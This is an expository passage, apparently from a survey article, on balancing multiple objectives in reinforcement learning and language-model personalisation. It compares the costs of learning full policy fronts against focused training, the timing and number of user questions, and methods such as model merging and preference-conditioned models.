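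Burnat did count questions against the budget when testing QUIVER, and gave every method the same search algorithm. But the version that only ran tests never asked the user anything and recommended a design as if all the objectives mattered equally. On the hardest problem, QUIVER's questions used about 38 of its 500 budget units, as much as seven or eight tests. A version that asked afterwards could have run that many fewer tests and asked the same number of questions at the end. Without such a version, the experiment shows the value of asking but gives little evidence about when to ask.

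Experiments should weight each question by how much of the user's time it takes. Chen and colleagues had assumed that setting minimum and desired limits took twice as much effort as making one comparison. When they timed people, it took about three times as long, and ranking a whole set of options took about four times as long. They reran their simulations with the measured times, and their method still came first on both problems. Weighing the user's time against computing time is harder, so it would help to report results for several ratios between the two.

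Both arms of the experiment should use the same rule to choose which pairs of policies to ask about, though the pairs need not be identical, since different policies exist at different times. For the robot's five finished policies, asking about the best pair, B and D, raises the expected utility to 7.75, while asking about a random pair raises it to 7.64 on average. If the arm that asks during training uses the best pair and the other uses a random one, the first has an advantage of 0.11 that has nothing to do with timing.

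The choice of users can also determine which method does better. For Zeng's four targets nearer the ends of the front, asking during training succeeded in 16 of 20 runs and PGMORL alone in 8 of 20. For the two balanced targets, PGMORL succeeded in all 10 runs and asking during training in 8. Either method would have looked clearly better if the experiment had included only the type of user that favored it. Li and Guo's main tests used only users with one dominant preference.

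Experiments should also vary the form of users' utility and the mistakes users make. *An Interactive Decision Tree-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithm* describes research in which some leading interactive algorithms performed unreliably with simulated users designed to resemble people. Real people would be the best test, but Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2021), in *Realistic Utility Functions Prove Difficult for State-of-the-Art Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Algorithms*, point out that it is hard to separate people's individual biases or repeat an experiment often enough to trust the result. Yadav and Deb (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Decision-Maker For Benchmarking Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Procedures*, propose a machine-learning model of a user as a common benchmark. Such a model can answer every method's questions in the same way, but the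 results are only as realistic as the model.

A fair experiment with a robot could compare two conditions that start from the same policies, saved when the learner finishes its seeding phase. In one condition, the user would answer five questions immediately, and the answers would direct the remaining training. In the other, general training would continue and the user would answer five questions at the end. Sharing a starting point removes some of the luck of individual runs, but the experiment would still need many starting points and should report how often training gets stuck in each condition. Ungredda and colleagues' test of a single question came close to this design because it mainly varied when the question was asked, but it used engineering problems instead of policies in training.

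## Several users, later changes and the user's time

The calculations so far have been for a single user. If a delivery company has fifty customers with different priorities, they can all choose from one finished front. Training that follows one customer's answers may not help the other forty-nine much.

### When a front costs less than focused training

Let *K* be the number of policies in the full front, *c* the cost of training one policy, *n* the number of users and *q* the cost of one user's queries. Training the front once and letting everyone choose from it costs

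*Kc* + *nq*

Focused training begins with a seeding phase, which costs *s*, and then trains only the *k* policies in the user's region of interest. If the learner starts afresh for each user, the total is

*n*(*s* + *kc* + *q*)

When the queries take the same effort either way, they cancel out, and learning the front takes less total effort once *n* exceeds *Kc* / (*s* + *kc*). Take the grid of 21 policies for three objectives, with *c* = 1, *s* = 2 and *k* = 4. The front takes 21 units and focused training takes 6 units per user, or 18 for three users and 24 for four, so the front takes less effort from the fourth user on. If a preference-conditioned policy covers the whole range for 5 units, it takes less effort even for one user, provided it performs as well at that user's weights as the focused policies would.

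The two approaches don't always need the same number of questions. With three kinds of reward, Alizadeh and colleagues' simulated users answered about 16 questions when the set was computed first and 42 when the questions came during planning. If each question adds 0.05 units, questions add 0.8 units per user for the front and 2.1 for focused training. The front then has a lower total from the third user on, with 23.4 units against 24.3 for three users.

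Focused training doesn't have to start afresh for each user, though. The seeding phase covers every tradeoff and uses no answers, so the learner can save the seeded policies and start each user's training from copies. The total training is then *s* + *nkc*, not counting queries. If the learner also keeps every policy it finishes, for later users it has to train only the policies that no earlier user needed.

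| Users | Full front | Focused, starting afresh | Focused, shared seeding | Focused, shared seeding and policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 21 | 12 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 21 | 18 | 14 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 21 | 24 | 18 | 14.0 |
| 5 | 21 | 30 | 22 | 15.7 |
| 12 | 21 | 72 | 50 | 21.3 |

Sharing the seeding phase moves the break-even point from the fourth user to the fifth, and sharing the policies as well moves it to the twelfth. The last column gives expected totals, assuming that users' preferences are independent and that each of the 21 policies is equally likely to be among the four a user needs. Real users' preferences are probably more alike, which would make the totals with sharing even lower.

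In the worst case, this last scheme uses 23 units to run the seeding phase and train all 21 policies. A designer who can't predict the number of users can therefore train policies on demand, keep them all, and use at most 2 units more than the front would have needed. But a new user may have to wait for training, while someone choosing from a finished front can start immediately.

Shao and colleagues use similar sharing in their algorithm for known decision processes, which infers a user's weights using a few basis policies. The algorithm first computes the best policy for each objective alone and asks the user to compare them. The favourite becomes the benchmark. It then finds the other basis policies without asking the user anything, so users with the same benchmark can share them. With five objectives there are five possible benchmarks, so a thousand users need at most five of these searches.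 Each user still has to answer more comparisons, and the algorithm still has to compute a policy for the weights it infers.

A conditioned policy avoids that last computation too. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained one for a simulated household robot that searches for objects. Its five objectives included speed, safety and how much of the house it explored. After 130 million training steps, the researchers froze the network and served each user by changing only the weights on the objectives.

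They also trained five separate policies, each with four times as much weight on one objective as on the others. When speed had the most weight, the conditioned policy and the separate policy both found the object in 56% of test episodes. When exploring the house had the most weight, the conditioned policy succeeded in 68% and the separate policy in 20%. The separate policies might have done better with a ratio other than four to one, but trying another ratio would have required retraining them.

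### Users who change their minds

In this comparison, a user who changes their mind counts as a new user. Someone who changes priorities three times has had four sets of preferences, so focused training that starts afresh each time takes 24 units, compared with 21 for the front. A small change within the region of interest doesn't count, because the user already has a suitable policy.

Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter who usually balances travel time, cost and comfort in the same way, but occasionally has an important meeting or a companion. A planner with several policies ready can switch to another for that trip, but a conventional planner would have to compute a new one. Hayes and colleagues also say that an agent with several policies can stay in service when preferences change, while an agent trained on a single reward has to be retrained.

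A narrowed set is less flexible. Suppose the delivery robot's learner has trained only A and B because the user's weight on speed was 0.7, and the user then decides that saving energy matters more.

| New weight on speed | Best policy on the full front | Best policy still available | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | C, worth 7 | B, worth 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | D, worth 7.5 | B, worth 5.5 | 2 |
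| 0.1 | E, worth 9 | B, worth 4.5 | 4.5 |

The company can still train D or E, but it needs a new budget and a simulator or robot to train with. The user may not think to ask for this if they have never seen how much energy a slower robot could save.

Learning a front prepares for such changes, but the designer must do it before knowing whether the user will need it. With the figures above, and assuming one user and no sharing, it is worthwhile on average only if the designer expects more than 2.5 later changes per user. A front helps only when preferences change. If the company fits a heavier battery, all 21 policies may perform differently and need retraining. Hayes and colleagues also distinguish changes in what people want from changes in the problem itself.

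Switching can also have drawbacks when the new policy already exists. In Hayes and colleagues' example of military purchasing, a truck may take a week to build and a submarine more than ten years. Governments revise their plans in the meantime, which amounts to choosing a new policy from a set computed earlier. But switching partway through can bring financial penalties, unbalanced forces and extra training for personnel. Having the front means the government doesn't have to plan again, but that benefit could be small compared with the drawbacks of switching.

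### How long the questions take

Asking during training ties the user to the training schedule. CBOB asks forty questions, so if a run took 20 hours, the user would get one about every half hour, including overnight. Training can either wait for each answer, leaving the machines idle while the user sleeps, or continue and risk working on the wrong tradeoffs.

Users spend much less time answering questions than being available to answer them. For *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) recruited 960 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person made 10 comparisons of written food suggestions or 20 comparisons of images, then judged three final candidates against the model's default response. Sessions averaged about 7.5 minutes, or roughly 25 seconds per judgement, including the time to read the instructions.

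At that pace, CBOB's forty questions would take about 17 minutes to answer, spread over the whole run. Comparing robot policies would probably take longer, since the user may have to watch recordings. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) notes that learning from repeated feedback adapts a system to its users but requires significant engagement from them.

Users can choose from a finished front in one sitting, as the Amsterdam traffic experts did, but the time depends on how the system chooses its questions. If the user compares the current favourite with every other policy in turn, 21 policies take 20 comparisons, or about 8 minutes. The *H* = 10 grid for four objectives has 286 policies, which would take about two hours to compare this way.

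Pădurean and colleagues tested USERALIGN, a method that needs far fewer comparisons than options. The system generates 20 texts or 40 images for each request. It then repeatedly shows the user the option it currently rates best and the one that could beat it by the most, given the answers so far. It treats each answer as correct and rules out any preferences inconsistent with it.

The table shows how often participants who followed their own tastes preferred the final choice to the model's default response, compared with a method that asked about random pairs.

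| Request | Comparisons | USERALIGN | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Food | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Images | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

An option picked at random, without asking the user any questions, beat the default only 43.8% of the time for food and 42.3% for images. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first five or ten answers. The standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the advantage of well-chosen pairs is fairly clear for food after 10 comparisons but not for images.

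Pădurean and colleagues treat every answer as correct, arguing that people usually have clear, stable preferences during a short session. This assumption is less plausible when the questions are hours or days apart, so a learner that asks during training has to allow for more inconsistent answers and may need extra questions to handle them.

The form of the question also matters. Hwang and colleagues asked people to compare recordings of the household robot, either one recording against another or one group against another. In a group comparison, the recordings on each side come from similar weights, so the difference between the sides is easier to see. They then measured how closely the inferred weights matched weights that experts chose, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

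| What the user provides | Match with experts' weights |
|---|---|
| 50 comparisons, one recording on each side | 0.358 |
| 500 comparisons, one recording on each side | 0.897 |
| 25 comparisons, two recordings on each side | 0.935 |
| 10 comparisons, five recordings on each side | 0.862 |
| One demonstration | 0.707 |
| One written instruction, which ChatGPT converts into weights | 0.614 |

Grouping reduces the number of answers but not necessarily the viewing time. Fifty comparisons of single recordings, 25 of pairs and 10 of groups of five all involve 100 recordings. The lower scores are also less impressive than they look, because if an expert puts 0.6 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the other four, equal weights on all five score 0.71.

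People also saw behaviour meant for the situation alongside behaviour meant for a different one, and judged which suited the situation better. They chose the intended behaviour 65% of the time when the weights came from 25 group comparisons, 60% when they came from a written instruction and 55% when they came from 50 single comparisons. An instruction takes perhaps a minute to write, so it may be a better starting point than a long series of questions. With a conditioned policy, the user can try the result immediately and correct it.

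### Setting tradeoffs in language models after training

Language models have far more users than a delivery robot, and those users want different balances of, for example, helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. *MAVIS* (2025) calls training a separate model for each user's preference weights extremely costly and not scalable. Developers can instead train one or more models that all users share and let each user set the tradeoff afterwards, either by merging models or by giving one model the preference weights as an input.

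Merging starts with several copies of the same base model. The developer tunes each copy for one objective, then averages their parameters according to the user's weights:

θ(**w**) = *w*₁θ₁ + *w*₂θ₂ + … + *w*_dθ_d

Rewarded Soups trains one copy of a model per objective, then merges the copies by taking a weighted average of their parameters. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a parameter that is 2 in the first copy and 1 in the second becomes 1.8 in the merged model. The same copies can be averaged with different weights for each new user, without more training.

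The weakness of merging is that nobody has trained the merged model itself. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) finds that merging copies tuned for single objectives often produces sharp tradeoffs, and that the merged model can collapse when some copies reason at length before answering and others don't. The paper attributes this to the copies drifting too far apart during tuning. It instead tunes each copy on a mixture of all the objectives, with extra emphasis on one. In tests on two base models, the resulting merged model did nearly as well on every objective as the model specialized for it. The study covered only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses.

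*Merge and Guide* (2025) also changes what the copies learn, by training them on combinations of rewards. It then uses the user's weights to calculate how much of each copy to put in the merged model. While that model writes, a second set of merged models estimates which continuations would suit the user and adjusts the probabilities of the next words.

Conditioning avoids merging. *Which Preferences to Train On?* presents MAESTRO, which trains a single model to follow weights written into the prompt, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful". One test prompt asked which animals a person could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed animals. With equal weights, it also advised the user to check local laws, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

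The paper's training costs for a 7-billion-parameter model with two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, show how the break-even calculation works out in practice.

| Approach | Training, in GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Eleven separate models, one per set of weights | 101.94 |
| Two models for merging | 18.53 |
| One conditioned model | 8.95 |

Each separate model took about 9.3 GPU hours, so the conditioned model took no longer to train than a model for one user. Merging takes about as many GPU hours as training separate models for two users, and fewer than training them for three or more. Focused training with a seeding phase could have competed with the conditioned model only if it had taken fewer GPU hours than a single ordinary run.

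The conditioned model did at least as well as the separate models on the assistant tasks, and it still outperformed the other methods when reward models not used in training scored the same responses. With only the prompt changed, a model trained on one pair of objectives could follow weights on another pair, over a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's.

With many users, a good average can hide poor results for some. Of three fixed schemes for choosing training weights, drawing mostly from the middle of the range worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore keeps shifting its training towards the weights it currently serves worst. On both pairs of objectives in one dataset, the user it served worst did better than under any rival method.

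### How many questions personalisation needs

The system still has to find each user's weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) does this without fixed objectives. It uses comparisons from many people to learn a few shared reward functions, and represents each person's preferences as a weighted sum of these functions. A new user only has to answer enough questions for the system to estimate their weights. The system asks about the pair of responses for which its prediction is least certain.

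This takes 10 to 20 questions, whereas learning a separate reward function for one person typically takes thousands of examples. The system steers the model's responses towards the user's reward function without retraining the model. In a test, real users preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default responses in 67% of comparisons.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine questions to users with model merging in *The Missing Coefficients*. For each of three tasks, they tuned 16 to 29 copies of a model, one per quality measure. Their method uses a user's choices between pairs of outputs to estimate how likely each set of weights is, then merges the copies using the average weights under that estimate. All the copies count equally until the user makes a first choice.

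They compared the result with that equal merge and with a model tuned separately on each user's choices. The table shows how often the user preferred the personalised merge, excluding ties and judgements that changed with the presentation order.

| Task | Choices per user | Against the equal merge | Against separate tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology summaries | 100 | 91.7% | 37.9% |
| Radiology summaries | 500 | 88.4% | 57.6% |
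| Image captions | 100 | 77.1% | 7.9% |
| Image captions | 500 | 78.7% | 16.0% |
| Stories | 100 | 64.3% | 36.1% |
| Stories | 500 | 76.1% | 49.0% |

With 10 choices per user, the personalised merge already beat the equal merge. Making 10 choices would take a person about four minutes at the pace of Pădurean and colleagues' participants. But with 100 choices, users preferred the separately tuned model on all three tasks, and with 500 choices they still strongly preferred it for captions.

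This seems to contradict the MAESTRO result, where one shared model did as well as separate ones. The results probably differ because the models were scored differently. MAESTRO's shared and separate models were all optimized for the same objectives used to score them, while some of Shen and colleagues' users wanted things that none of the quality measures covered. Separate tuning can capture such preferences from the user's choices, but merging can only rebalance what the merged copies have already learned.

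Part of the gap may also come from how Shen and colleagues estimated the weights. Another method used the same copies and choices but allowed negative weights. With 100 choices, its output for captions beat theirs 84% of the time. Language models simulated nearly all the users in these tests, and the only human check used one annotator, who was also an author, so the exact percentages may not hold for real people.

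The number of questions also depends on how long the answers remain useful. Pădurean and colleagues' method finds the best response to one request, so the user has to start again with the next. Shen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both infer weights that also apply to later requests, so the user only has to answer questions again when their preferences change.

When users share a model, their time can soon cost more than the training. Pădurean and colleagues paid $1.80 per session. Assuming a GPU hour costs $2, MAESTRO's conditioned model costs about $18 to train, so the sessions cost more than the training from the tenth user on. Sessions for a hundred users would cost $180, and a separate training run for each user would add about $1,850.
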